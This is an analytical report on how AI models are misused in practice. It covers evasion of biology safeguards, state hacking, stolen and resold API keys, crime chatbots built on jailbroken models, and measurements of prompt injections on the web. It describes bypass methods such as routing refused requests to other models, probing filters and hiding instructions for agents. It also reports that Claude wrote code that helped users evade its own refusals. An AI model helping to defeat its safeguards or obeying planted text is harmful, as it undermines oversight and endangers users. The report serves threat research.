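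### Biologists who switched models

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application to study chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The applicants planned to work at a military research institute, looking for changes that would make the virus spread better or evade immunity. Such research could help in designing vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous.

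Anthropic traced the request to a platform that let dozens of life scientists use American models in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developers knew that refusals annoyed these customers, so they built a fallback that sent refused requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator had access again within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models from the start. Before releasing the change, they ran a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers had described the job as reducing excessive refusals.

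Another researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. This person exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic says that the researcher had to use these models because its better ones had stronger safeguards, and that the help they gave was mostly clerical.

The two cases support the prediction that strong safeguards push some users towards other models. In the cost model's example, an attacker downloads an open-weight model, whereas software switched the chikungunya researchers to another company's hosted model. Anthropic cannot tell from its own records how good that model was, so it cannot tell how much its safeguards reduced the help the researchers received.

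Other requests got through. A customer of another reseller used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was about how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. Claude helped because the aim was to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly for medical purposes, and met little resistance. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices from making known biological weapons, and this research was about new compounds.

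Anthropic says that these people are working scientists and that it does not claim they intended harm. In 30 days of activity from what it calls "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. In all five cases it published, people got round its regional restrictions, which clearly breaks its rules but is weak evidence of a weapons programme. Anthropic withheld the names of the laboratories and countries to protect the scientists, so outsiders can't investigate further.

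### Old methods, and the people able to use them

OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that attackers were adding AI to methods they already had, and found no evidence of new tactics. One group of Chinese-speaking hackers used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and debug their tools. Although they discussed encryption with it in detail, they protected their malware's traffic with a simple fixed key. The model refused openly malicious requests, so a Russian-speaking malware developer asked for innocent-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere.

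A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that attackers had begun using malware that queries a language model while it runs, as well as using AI to work more productively. Its list of malware with new AI features included four such programs, two of which it had seen in real operations.

APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used one of these programs against Ukraine. The program prompted Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, for commands that would gather documents into a folder. Getting commands from a model was new for malware in live use, but a competent programmer could have written them in advance. Another program, designed to rewrite its own code to avoid detection, could not yet break into anything.

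Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) gave stronger evidence of a new ability. Criminals had planned a mass attack using a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Google's researchers told the maker about the flaw, and this warning may have prevented the attack. They have high confidence that the criminals used an AI model, though probably not Gemini, to find the flaw and write the code that exploited it. The code was as tidy as a textbook example and included an invented severity score. These clues are better evidence that a model wrote the code than that it found the flaw. The exploit let an attacker who had a valid password skip the second step of a login. The researchers also say that attackers still use AI mostly for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary users do, and that it has brought no breakthrough in propaganda.

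Anthropic made the bolder claim in September that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. It also describes the attacks themselves as familiar ones that rely on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing. An old method becomes more dangerous if more people can use it, so OpenAI's finding that attackers had no new tactics in 2025 doesn't refute Anthropic's claim about who can carry out an attack.

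Some cases do suggest that AI can replace skilled people. The lone hacktivist who attacked European parties also built a search engine over tens of millions of stolen records that let anyone search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. A Chinese operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to approach potential informants in Syria in the local dialect and translate their replies as they arrived. In 2025, Anthropic described North Korean workers who held remote programming jobs under false pretences and seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without Claude.

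Many of the other attackers already had skills or experience. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes two Chinese undergraduates who ran an automated operation for finding software flaws. According to Anthropic, the two belonged to a larger group, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The ShinyHunters collective was already known for large thefts. Engineers in Yemen who used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket had the hardware and expertise to test-fire one. The test apparently failed, and they asked Claude why within hours.

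The study of 832 accounts offers some support for Anthropic's view. Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (r = 0.28) between a user's technical skill and the rest of their risk score, so people with little skill could still be among the more worrying cases. But the rest of the score includes potential as well as actual harm. Investigators also had to judge skill partly from work that Claude may have done, which makes it hard to tell an expert from a beginner who had Claude's help.

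The study also shows how much the selection of cases can affect the impression a threat report gives. In most of the hacking operations in the September report, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack, but only 6.5% of the 832 accounts used Claude to move through a victim's network. The two figures measure different things over different periods, so they can't be compared exactly. Still, a reader who knew only the September cases would probably overestimate how often attackers hand a live intrusion over to AI.

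AI has probably narrowed the skill gap, especially in programming, translation and sorting stolen data, but the cases don't establish that it has closed the gap. Measuring uplift properly would require comparing what similar attackers achieve with and without a model, and a developer sees only the attackers who use one.

### The dispute over an AI-run espionage campaign

A similar argument followed Anthropic's announcement in November 2025 that it had disrupted a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign, GTG-1002. The attackers had connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools and let it carry out much of the operation. Some security researchers doubted the account, objecting that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces other defenders can use to recognise an intruder, and that the attackers' tools were not new.

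Guru and colleagues have since agreed that the tools were open-source programs. They counted 30 techniques in the campaign, about as many as in each of dozens of medium-risk cases, but gave it the maximum risk score of 100. They think it stood out because Claude linked the techniques together and decided what to do next during the attack, which ATT&CK has no category for.

This reasonably answers the complaint that the tools were old, since a new way of combining old tools can still make an attack faster or cheaper. But it doesn't make the original account any easier to check, because Anthropic designed the score and applied it to records that outsiders don't have. Its September 2026 report does include indicators for many of the newer cases, which lets other companies look for the same attackers. Indicators can confirm that an attacker used a certain server, but usually not that a model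 made the decisions.

### Commercial interests and outside confirmation

Developers have a commercial interest in how they describe misuse. A company that reports that its model could replace a team of hackers, and explains how it stopped the misuse, is also advertising the model and its safeguards. Anthropic uses its biology cases to argue for giving the most capable biological tools only to users it has approved, which is also how it wants to sell them. OpenAI has an interest in reassuring customers when it says its models gave attackers nothing new.

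A developer's choice of subject can also matter. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons against American technology policy and tariffs. The report first appeared in a collection about Chinese influence on American debates over AI. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also includes an edited image of a data centre that a probably fake account posted on X. OpenAI depends on data centres and has a stake in those debates. These reports don't show that most criticism of data centres comes from China, though OpenAI's stake is no reason to think it invented the accounts.

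Admissions that embarrass a developer deserve more trust. Anthropic, for example, gained little by disclosing that Claude stayed in character with seriously ill users of a fake dating app, or that Claude wrote the code that helped biologists get around its refusals.

Outsiders have confirmed parts of several cases. Microsoft described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks in July 2026, two months before Anthropic did. The journalism network Forbidden Stories reported in 2023 on a surveillance company whose product closely resembles one that Anthropic found someone building with Claude. The FBI warned about a scam in which fake lawyers offered to recover victims' losses, and OpenAI later found the scammers using ChatGPT. In at least one case, hackers had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that security companies had already connected to phishing.

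This corroboration mostly covers the operations and the people behind them, and rarely what AI contributed. For example, the security company Trellix had documented a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions, and OpenAI found accounts whose activity overlapped with it. But OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the campaign's malware.

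## The trade in stolen accounts, resold access and jailbreak services

Several of the operations in the developers' reports used stolen or resold access to models. The hacktivist and the ShinyHunters affiliates used stolen API keys, and the studio behind the fake dating apps reached Claude through resellers. Sellers in the market for such access offer stolen keys, accounts opened under false identities, cheap access for people in countries that a provider doesn't serve, and chatbots advertised as tools for crime. Many of their customers only want help with things that a model wouldn't refuse to do.

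### Stolen keys and who pays for them

The hacktivist found API keys by searching published code, where programmers sometimes leave them by accident. Thieves can also break into private systems and take keys, as Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) explains.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes attackers who used stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to run Claude and other models at the victims' expense. Sysdig, a security company that sells protection against such attacks, estimated that a victim could lose more than $100,000 a day if the thief used Claude 3 Opus, an advanced model at the time. Earlier that year, it had estimated that a victim could lose $46,000 a day with an older Claude model.

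MSSP Alert, a trade publication, reports that one victim was actually billed less, between $24,000 and $30,000, for a burst of 80,000 requests in three hours in July 2024. Sysdig counted 61,000 requests in what seems to be the same burst, so the reported bill may also be too high. A single user typically makes 500 to 1,000 requests a day, which suggests that the thief had automated the requests and perhaps sold or shared the access.

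Sysdig also reports that requests rose tenfold that July, but 76,000 of the roughly 85,000 requests it recorded over several months came in two bursts, on 11 and 24 July. The number of internet addresses taking part doubled over the first half of the year, which is better evidence that more people were doing this.

How much a stolen key lowers C, the cost of trying, depends on how the thief uses it. The thief saves cents on a few chatbot questions but can save thousands of dollars on an agent that runs around the clock. AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude, so an attacker who ran ten of that size every day for three weeks would save almost $18,000.

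The stolen key also lowers q, because the thief's activity appears under the owner's account. However, F is higher than for an ordinary jailbreak, because using a stolen key is a crime in itself, while jailbreaking a model from one's own account may only break the provider's terms. A thief has to believe that the lower risk of being caught makes up for the heavier penalty.

The chance of success, p, usually stays about the same, because the safeguards still apply. But Microsoft gives approved customers full control over their content filters, so a key stolen from one of them could come with weaker safeguards.

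### What people did with stolen access

Some of the victims' accounts kept records of the requests, so Sysdig could read them. About 95% of the content was role-play. Sysdig traced one user to a Russian university, where they were building a chatbot to show students their timetables and marks as a graduation project. Amazon had restricted its services in Russia because of the war in Ukraine. Sysdig believes the student's requests went through a bot hosted outside the country, so the student may have used somebody else's service without stealing anything. Another user wanted help getting a perfect score in a puzzle.

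The true share of harmless use may be lower than these records suggest. Some thieves checked whether an account kept records and left it alone if it did, and others turned logging off. People planning a crime have more reason to take such precautions than people writing stories. Still, the logs show that a thief may steal a key to make money, while the person who uses it wants a model that they can't afford or that isn't available in their country.

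### The case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' keys to make forbidden images with DALL·E, an OpenAI image model that Microsoft offers through its Azure cloud service. It sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia that December. In February 2025 it named four of them, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The account below is based on Microsoft's allegations, not a court's findings.

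Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators, providers and users. The creators wrote the software, and the providers adapted it and supplied it to the users, often with several levels of service at different prices. Microsoft says the software had a simple interface, so users could use stolen keys without knowing how to program. The group's server forwarded their requests to Microsoft with a stolen key attached. The software also reported which requests the filters had blocked, which helped the group learn how to get round the filters.

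The group had combined stolen access with a way past the safeguards. Microsoft says the group's members made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The complaint describes seven users, four of whom made such images. The other three do not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules, so some people in the network may simply have wanted to use the model for free.

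Microsoft does not give the group's prices or income. After the lawsuit became public, Microsoft's lawyers received emails from people who seemed to be members blaming other members. One email claimed that a server in the network had more than 3,500 users and that the group might have stolen millions from Azure. These numbers are weak evidence because the writer was trying to get others into trouble. The keys' owners lost credit they had paid for, and Microsoft spent months investigating. The scheme also harmed the people in the images, who had no part in it.

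A court order let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. Members then turned on one another, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft takes this reaction as a sign of a powerful deterrent. The members were clearly alarmed, but the group had already lost the use of its stolen keys in September 2024, when they were replaced. Microsoft expected the group to resume if it got more keys.

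As one way of calculating damages, Microsoft asked for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of bypassing its protections, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million. An American company may find it hard to collect damages from somebody in Iran. Microsoft was also preparing to refer members to the police in several countries, and it left two people in the United States unnamed to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a running list of its actions against cybercrime, reports the seizure but no damages, arrests or convictions in this case, though it reports arrests or prison sentences in others.

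### Transfer stations and false accounts

OpenAI's API is not directly available in China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic forbids sales in regions it doesn't support. Chinese customers can get around these restrictions through resellers known as transfer stations. A customer pays the reseller, often through a Chinese payment app, and receives a key issued by the reseller, so the customer doesn't need an account with the American company.

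In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied such services, which they call shadow APIs. They began with papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 whose published code used a language model through a programming interface. The code for 21 of these sent requests to at least one such reseller. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the resellers' addresses, which led to more papers and resellers, and repeated the search until they found no new ones. This produced a total of 17 resellers and 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places with restricted access, such as China.

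This is good evidence that people use resellers for ordinary work. It doesn't show how widely other customers use them, because Zhang and colleagues could find only resellers whose addresses appeared in public code, and someone who uses a reseller for fraud has no reason to publish their code.

The resellers were hard to hold to account. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper. Reselling breaks the providers' terms, and the researchers say it also breaks Chinese regulations.

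These services charge less than the official price, even though they have to pay for a model and make a profit. Zhang and colleagues could not see how the services got their access, but other sources point to several cheap ways to get it. Google reported in 2026 that attackers were registering accounts automatically, using up the free trials and moving on to new accounts. They also got anonymous access to premium services through professionally made software that passes requests on to a model.

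False accounts can be very cheap when made in bulk. Microsoft says that Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam, created about 750 million false Microsoft accounts and sold accounts and tools for getting past identity checks. The group earned millions of dollars. A total of $7.5 million, for example, would be one cent for each account it created. These were ordinary Microsoft accounts, and AI companies may have stricter checks. After Microsoft seized the group's websites and servers, false registrations fell by about 60%.

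Suppose, with invented figures, that a transfer station spends $1 to register a false account, gets $5 of free credit with it, and sells that credit for $2. It makes $1 on each account. If the provider closes half of the accounts before anyone uses them, the station has to register two for each one it can sell, which costs $2 and leaves no profit. Checks at registration can therefore put a reseller out of business without catching every false account.

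The transfer station can also make money by selling its customers' conversations. It handles every request and answer in readable form, so it can record them, and the buyers include AI laboratories that need training material. If the records from each account in the example brought in another 50 cents, the station would make a profit again, even with half of its accounts closed. It could also afford to charge customers less than it pays for the model. Those customers may not know that the station sells their conversations, which could include a company's code or private details about other people.

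Resellers can also save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model for the one they advertise. Zhang and colleagues compared answers from three popular resellers with those from the official services. On a test of medical knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions correctly through Google, but only about 37% through the resellers. The researchers also used a method that identifies a model from its answers. Of the 24 models they checked this way, 11 failed, and another three differed substantially from the originals. Some of the failures matched a specific different model, which suggests that the reseller had substituted it. Others may have had technical causes.

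Buyers who get the wrong model also lose out, as do people who rely on their work. Zhang and colleagues found that, by their measure, some of the resold models gave answers nearly twice as harmful as those of the official versions, while others gave less harmful answers. A researcher who tests a jailbreak through such a service could publish a success rate that does not apply to the model named in the paper.

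Resellers also have their keys stolen. Of the 17 services, 11 used One API or New API, free programs for managing many keys and customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group says attackers regularly take keys from installations of these programs, for example because the owner never changed the default password. The thieves can then resell the keys. A provider that investigates a harmful request may then find an account in a false name, run by a reseller who knows nothing about the request. This makes it much harder to tell who misused the model, or even which country they live in.

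### Chatbots sold as tools for crime

Some sellers offer a finished chatbot instead of access to a known model. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of these services. The researchers collected 13,353 advertisements posted on nine criminal marketplaces and hacking forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Filtering these with GPT-4 and checking the results by hand left 25 advertisements for 14 services. Nearly all were advertised as able to write malware, and many also as able to produce phishing emails or fake websites.

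The researchers obtained copies of nine services, buying seven and getting two as free samples. They then tried to identify the model behind each one by reading its code or watching the data it sent.

| Service | Advertised price in 2023 | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|
| BLACKHATGPT | $199 a month | Unknown; the seller took payment and delivered nothing |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI's Davinci-002 |
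| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 |
| WormGPT | €109 a month | Unknown; the seller took payment and delivered nothing |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | Apparently GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI's Davinci-003 |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Apparently an open-weight Llama 2 model with no safeguards |
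| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003, according to the service itself |

In six of the seven cases with some evidence of which model was used, the model came from OpenAI. Sellers using the older Davinci models, which Lin and colleagues class as uncensored, may not have needed a jailbreak. Buyers were mostly paying to use an ordinary model without having to bypass its safeguards or open an account themselves. This fits the prediction that people who find reusable jailbreaks will sell a finished service.

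Lin and colleagues point out that even the most expensive chatbot cost half as much as the Charybdis worm, a finished piece of malware on sale for $399. The chatbots may have been a worse bargain than this comparison suggests, because a customer still had to get working code out of the chatbot and might have to pay again the next month.

WormGPT was the best known of these services and the only one whose income the researchers could estimate. They found two of its cryptocurrency addresses, which received 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023, and put the total at $28,325. But the amounts they give, 0.24 bitcoin and 2.41 ether, would have been worth only about $11,000 at that summer's exchange rates, which fits better with 84 payments of around €109 each. Either sum is modest for a service that made international news, though WormGPT may have had other addresses.

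This income is also poor evidence of how much harm WormGPT did. Lin and colleagues paid for it and never received access, and users of criminal forums complained of the same thing. Some buyers must therefore have been defrauded. Would-be criminals are convenient targets for fraud because they can hardly go to the police.

Sellers who rely on another company's model can lose their business when that company changes its products. OpenAI retired the Davinci models in January 2024, and WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. By March, only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained were still available. Yet 24 of the original 25 advertisements remained online, so counting advertisements would have overestimated how many products still worked.

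Lin and colleagues also counted 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, public websites where people can build and share them. Those on FlowGPT had an average usage count of about 10,600, compared with 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary chatbots there. The researchers call this alarming, but they may have counted many chatbots that weren't made for crime. They searched for terms from the criminal advertisements, kept chatbots whose descriptions a program rated as unsuitable for work, and asked each one for malware, phishing emails or fake websites. A chatbot counted if it gave at least one usable answer in three attempts. One made for erotic stories could pass all these tests, and the usage counts don't show what people asked the chatbots for.

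Of the 198 free chatbots, 143 showed the wording of their jailbreaks to anyone who looked, much as the enthusiasts on Reddit and Discord did. The paid services had a reason to hide theirs, because a customer who could copy the jailbreak would not need to pay for another month.

### The "custom" model that ran on Gemini

More recent sellers claim to have built their own models. The seller of Xanthorox advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" that would write malware and phishing messages by itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that the seller had connected free, publicly available software to several commercial models, including Google's own Gemini, rather than building a custom model. Google closed the accounts and projects that it linked to Xanthorox.

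The false claim probably helped sales, since services that claimed a specially trained model often cost more in 2023 than those that ran on jailbroken ones. The claim of privacy may have mattered even more to criminals. Customers who believed it would have expected no outside company to see their requests, and so would have underestimated q in the cost model, because the requests were going to providers that could investigate and ban them.

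Google concludes that criminals struggle to build their own models and rely on mature commercial ones instead. Sellers who want to serve many customers therefore need a steady supply of API keys, which creates a market for stolen keys. The victims of these thefts pay for the computing that the sellers' customers use.

### Why open-weight models rarely appear on the market

Open-weight models should suit these sellers well, because no provider can cut off access. FreedomGPT apparently used one. Its customers paid $10 for 100 messages to a model that anyone could download for free, so they were paying to use a computer and to avoid setting up the model themselves. Some of the free chatbots on FlowGPT could also use Pygmalion-13B, another open-weight model without safeguards. These services don't run up a bill on a stolen account, so the loss falls on whoever the customer attacks.

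The cost model predicted that criminals would use open-weight models more often as hosted models became harder to jailbreak. The trade in chatbots gives that prediction little support so far. Xanthorox relied on commercial models well after capable open-weight ones became available. Its seller may have wanted the best possible answers, or may have had cheap API keys, which would remove much of the price advantage of open-weight models.

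But a market is a poor place to look for people who use open-weight models, because someone who can run a model at home doesn't need a seller. The known cases come from investigations of particular operations, such as Russian state hackers' use of malware that queried Qwen and a Chinese influence campaign that ran models on local computers. These cases show that attackers use open-weight models, but not how many do. The models have also improved a great deal since Lin and colleagues collected advertisements in 2023, so their study is weak evidence of what criminals would choose now.

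### Curiosity about a restricted model

Some people get into a model without permission for reasons other than saving money or committing a crime. In April 2026, a group on the chat service Discord used a contractor's credentials to reach Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users. The group reportedly used it for harmless tasks.

For people like these, much of V is the chance to try something that almost nobody else can. An open-weight model can't offer that, however capable it is, and Anthropic's decision to restrict access may have made its model more attractive to them. C was also low because the Discord group already had a working login. In the sandbox case, by contrast, a criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time.

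The group never had the model's weights, so Anthropic could end its access by cancelling the credentials. Until then, the same login would also have worked for someone who wanted to build exploits.

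## Prompt injections found on the web and in real attacks

People who plant prompt injections want to take someone else's data or money, or to influence what that person's assistant does, whereas jailbreakers and buyers of stolen keys want to use a model themselves. Planting an injection doesn't require an account with the AI company, so the company has no account to ban.

The value of a successful injection (V in the cost model) depends on what people allow their assistants to do. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 report by Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given AI agents access to their email, 29% to cloud storage and 20% to financial accounts. Each new permission makes the same planted text more valuable to the attacker without any extra work.

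### From planted text to the agent's action

Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found a campaign against coding agents. The attackers published a page that looked like documentation for a Python library (a package of ready-made code) and pushed it up the search results. An agent asked to fix a programmer's error might open the page while looking for a solution.

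The agent's model then reads the page and the programmer's request as one stream of text and can't reliably separate instructions from information. The attackers had written, in a part of the page hidden from human visitors, that the fix required a $3 licence key, and had included directions for buying it. An agent that accepted this as part of its task and could use a cryptocurrency wallet would send them the money.

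The attack fails if the agent never opens the page, if the model ignores the text, or if the agent can't spend money without asking. Zscaler tested the page on its own agent with 26 models, and the agent paid when running four of them. The attack was a real attempt, but Mascellino mentions no victims, so its only known successes were in that test. The attackers also tried to sell the fake key to human programmers.

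Zscaler's second case was a site imitating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text that presented the site as the genuine one. Two models rated it as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. When Zscaler also gave them the real site, no model rated the imitation as legitimate.

### How many public pages contain injections

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses and found 27,860 matches. The researchers checked these matches, many of them in groups of similar cases, to remove tutorials and news articles about injections. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

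The pages came from only 285 hosts (roughly, websites) out of 24.8 million. Site operators had written about 81% of the injections themselves. Another 18% were in material that other people had placed on a site, such as job adverts, and fewer than 2% were in user comments and similar posts. Only a small part of the total therefore came from strangers planting text on somebody else's website, which is how people often picture this attack.

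To study motives, Khodayari and colleagues added injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They grouped all 15,387 injections by meaning and judged each group's purpose. Some injections had more than one purpose, so the rows in this table overlap.

| Purpose | Injections | Share of all injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 57.8% | 1,864 |
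| Protecting personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 | 26.6% | 1,795 |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | 20.1% | 245 |
| Replacing the AI system's task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 17.1% | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 9.9% | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.08% | 10 |

The share of injections that are harmful depends on how harm is defined. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption, promotion and data theft as offensive, which could cover as many as two thirds of the injections. But a site owner who makes a scraper (a program that copies web pages in bulk) return random numbers may only be defending their own content. If only data theft and the 157 injections containing commands, such as an order to delete a database, count as harmful, the share is about 1%.

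Even the number of hosts may be higher than the number of people planting these injections. One instruction, to repeat a fixed piece of text forever, appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts, and a single operator or a shared piece of software could be responsible for all 1,018.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Closed models followed it in five of 800 trials, while small open-weight models reading plain text did so 8% of the time. In six trials a model recognised the injection and followed it anyway. The models had no tools, so the test did not measure whether a user would lose anything.

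### Whether the number is growing

Google searched for prompt injections in several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. It searched for common phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. It found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, attempts to win recommendations, and helpful notes asking an assistant to add context to its summary. The malicious category, which covered data theft and destruction, grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

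Google gave no counts, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The archive's editions also vary in size, which could account for some of the increase if Google didn't adjust for it. Most of the malicious text seemed to come from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking. Google's example of attempted data theft was an experiment by the site's author.

Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages they studied and found that 66% of those archived a year earlier already contained an injection. Many injections therefore last a long time, but this figure doesn't measure how fast the total is growing, because the researchers started from pages that had an injection in October 2025 and so missed any page whose owner had removed one by then.

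Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as slowly filling up with traps for AI agents. Google's figures suggest that the number of pages with these traps is growing, but from a very low level if there were only about eight per million.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports a more alarming mix. In its monitoring data, 28.6% of injections tried to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% tried to destroy data, 8.1% promoted malicious websites and 6.2% tried to trigger payments. The report's text puts the share that tried to get past content moderation at 9.5%. A chart in the report shows 5.5%, but its shares add up to roughly 100% only with the higher figure. Using that figure, at least 38% of the injections fell into categories that Palo Alto Networks rates as high or critical severity.

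These ratings describe what would happen if an AI system obeyed, however unlikely that is. One "critical" case is a personal website whose footer asks any AI that reads it for its company's contact details. Palo Alto Networks also drew on its own security monitoring, which isn't a random sample of the web, and published percentages without totals. Its figures show the range of things people try, but the crawl by Khodayari and colleagues is a better guide to how common they are.

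Text addressed to an AI system can also be a precaution. Palo Alto Networks opens its report by asking AI agents to treat the examples as educational and not to follow them.

### Pranks on passing machines

One writer's article about web accessibility contained a hidden instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Palo Alto Networks gives this as an example of low-severity disruption and does not report that any AI system complied. The writer had little to gain except amusement or the thought of wasting a scraper's time but, as with jailbreaking for fun, hiding the instruction took almost no effort.

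### Academic papers and job applications

Some researchers have hidden instructions in an academic paper, hoping that a reviewer will give it to a chatbot and get a favourable verdict. Palo Alto Networks lists this, along with "hire me" prompts in CVs, among the real but low-impact injections known before its study.

These were attempts, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the hidden text changed a review, because a reviewer's conversation with a chatbot is private. Researchers who hide text in their papers also take a risk that most attackers avoid, since an editor who finds it can see their names on the paper. They may expect nobody to look, or feel that a reviewer who leaves the reading to a chatbot deserves to be misled.

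Job candidates and employers both use prompt injections in hiring. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 injections, across 23 hosts, that promoted a job candidate. They also found employers' application forms with instructions meant to expose applicants who had let an AI agent fill in the form.

### Companies that want assistants to recommend them

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already written. Some companies add an instruction to remember them as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this in its memory, it may favour the company in later, unrelated conversations.

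Microsoft (2026) looked for such links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software lets a company add these buttons with almost no effort, and its makers advertise it as a way to grow. The companies probably see the buttons as an extension of the tricks they already use to rise in search results, and expect no worse penalty.

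When the visitor clicks, the assistant receives the company's words as though the visitor had typed them, so they look more trustworthy than text on a web page would. A safeguard that separates the user's instructions from outside content may not help, because this text arrives as part of the user's instructions.

The companies tried this on real people, but it is less clear how well it worked. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and changed over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own assistant, Copilot. It didn't report how many people clicked or whether any assistant changed a recommendation. Someone who got a biased answer would also have no obvious reason to connect it with a button they clicked weeks before.

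### Scammers and thieves

In December 2025, Palo Alto Networks found a fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses" with 24 injection attempts on the page. They were meant to make AI systems that check advertisements approve the scam. The company knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad checker in use. It also reported an injection meant to make an agent send $5,000 to the attacker's PayPal account, again with no reported victim. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten more from live websites, including attempts at fraud and at stealing API keys.

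Coding agents are more promising targets because they can often run commands and read the keys stored on a programmer's computer. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a case that the security company Forever Security found on a customer's machine. Somebody had planted an instruction file of the kind that coding agents read automatically. The instructions directed the agent to install malware and send out session tokens, which a thief can use to take over a logged-in account.

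Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did any meaningful damage. It could not establish how the file got there, though it suspects a compromised website. After this real attempt, its researchers made the attack work on both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code in demonstrations. The account comes from one company, which has an interest in the threat being serious.

A prompt injection succeeded in the sandbox case that Anthropic reported, and a criminal obtained an AI vendor's live credentials. Anthropic also lists injections against OpenClaw, an AI agent with broad access to its user's computer, as a method of opportunistic criminals, but it doesn't describe a particular attack.

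Other thieves have attacked the software around the model, without needing to deceive the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that in early 2026 attackers distributed packages with hidden code, disguised as add-ons for OpenClaw. In late March, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed to have compromised several popular software packages, including LiteLLM, which connects programs to many AI providers. The group used the packages to steal cloud keys and other credentials, then made money from the stolen credentials through ransomware and extortion gangs.

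TeamPCP's thefts were ordinary malware attacks, and they succeeded on a scale that nobody has shown for prompt injection. Google's incident responders worked on numerous cases. Listing these thefts as "attacks on AI agents" would make prompt injection look far more successful than it is.

### Reported flaws are not attacks

Much of the alarming news about injections comes from researchers who find and report weaknesses, which is not evidence that criminals have exploited them. For example, researchers at Salt Labs sent a specially prepared email to a Gmail account connected to Manus, an AI agent. Manus ran code from the email and warned the account's owner only afterwards. According to TechRadar, the code was harmless and the flaw has since been patched.

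*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing injection tools for use against AI agents. This is evidence that criminals intend to attack agents and are investing in doing so, but not that anyone has been harmed.

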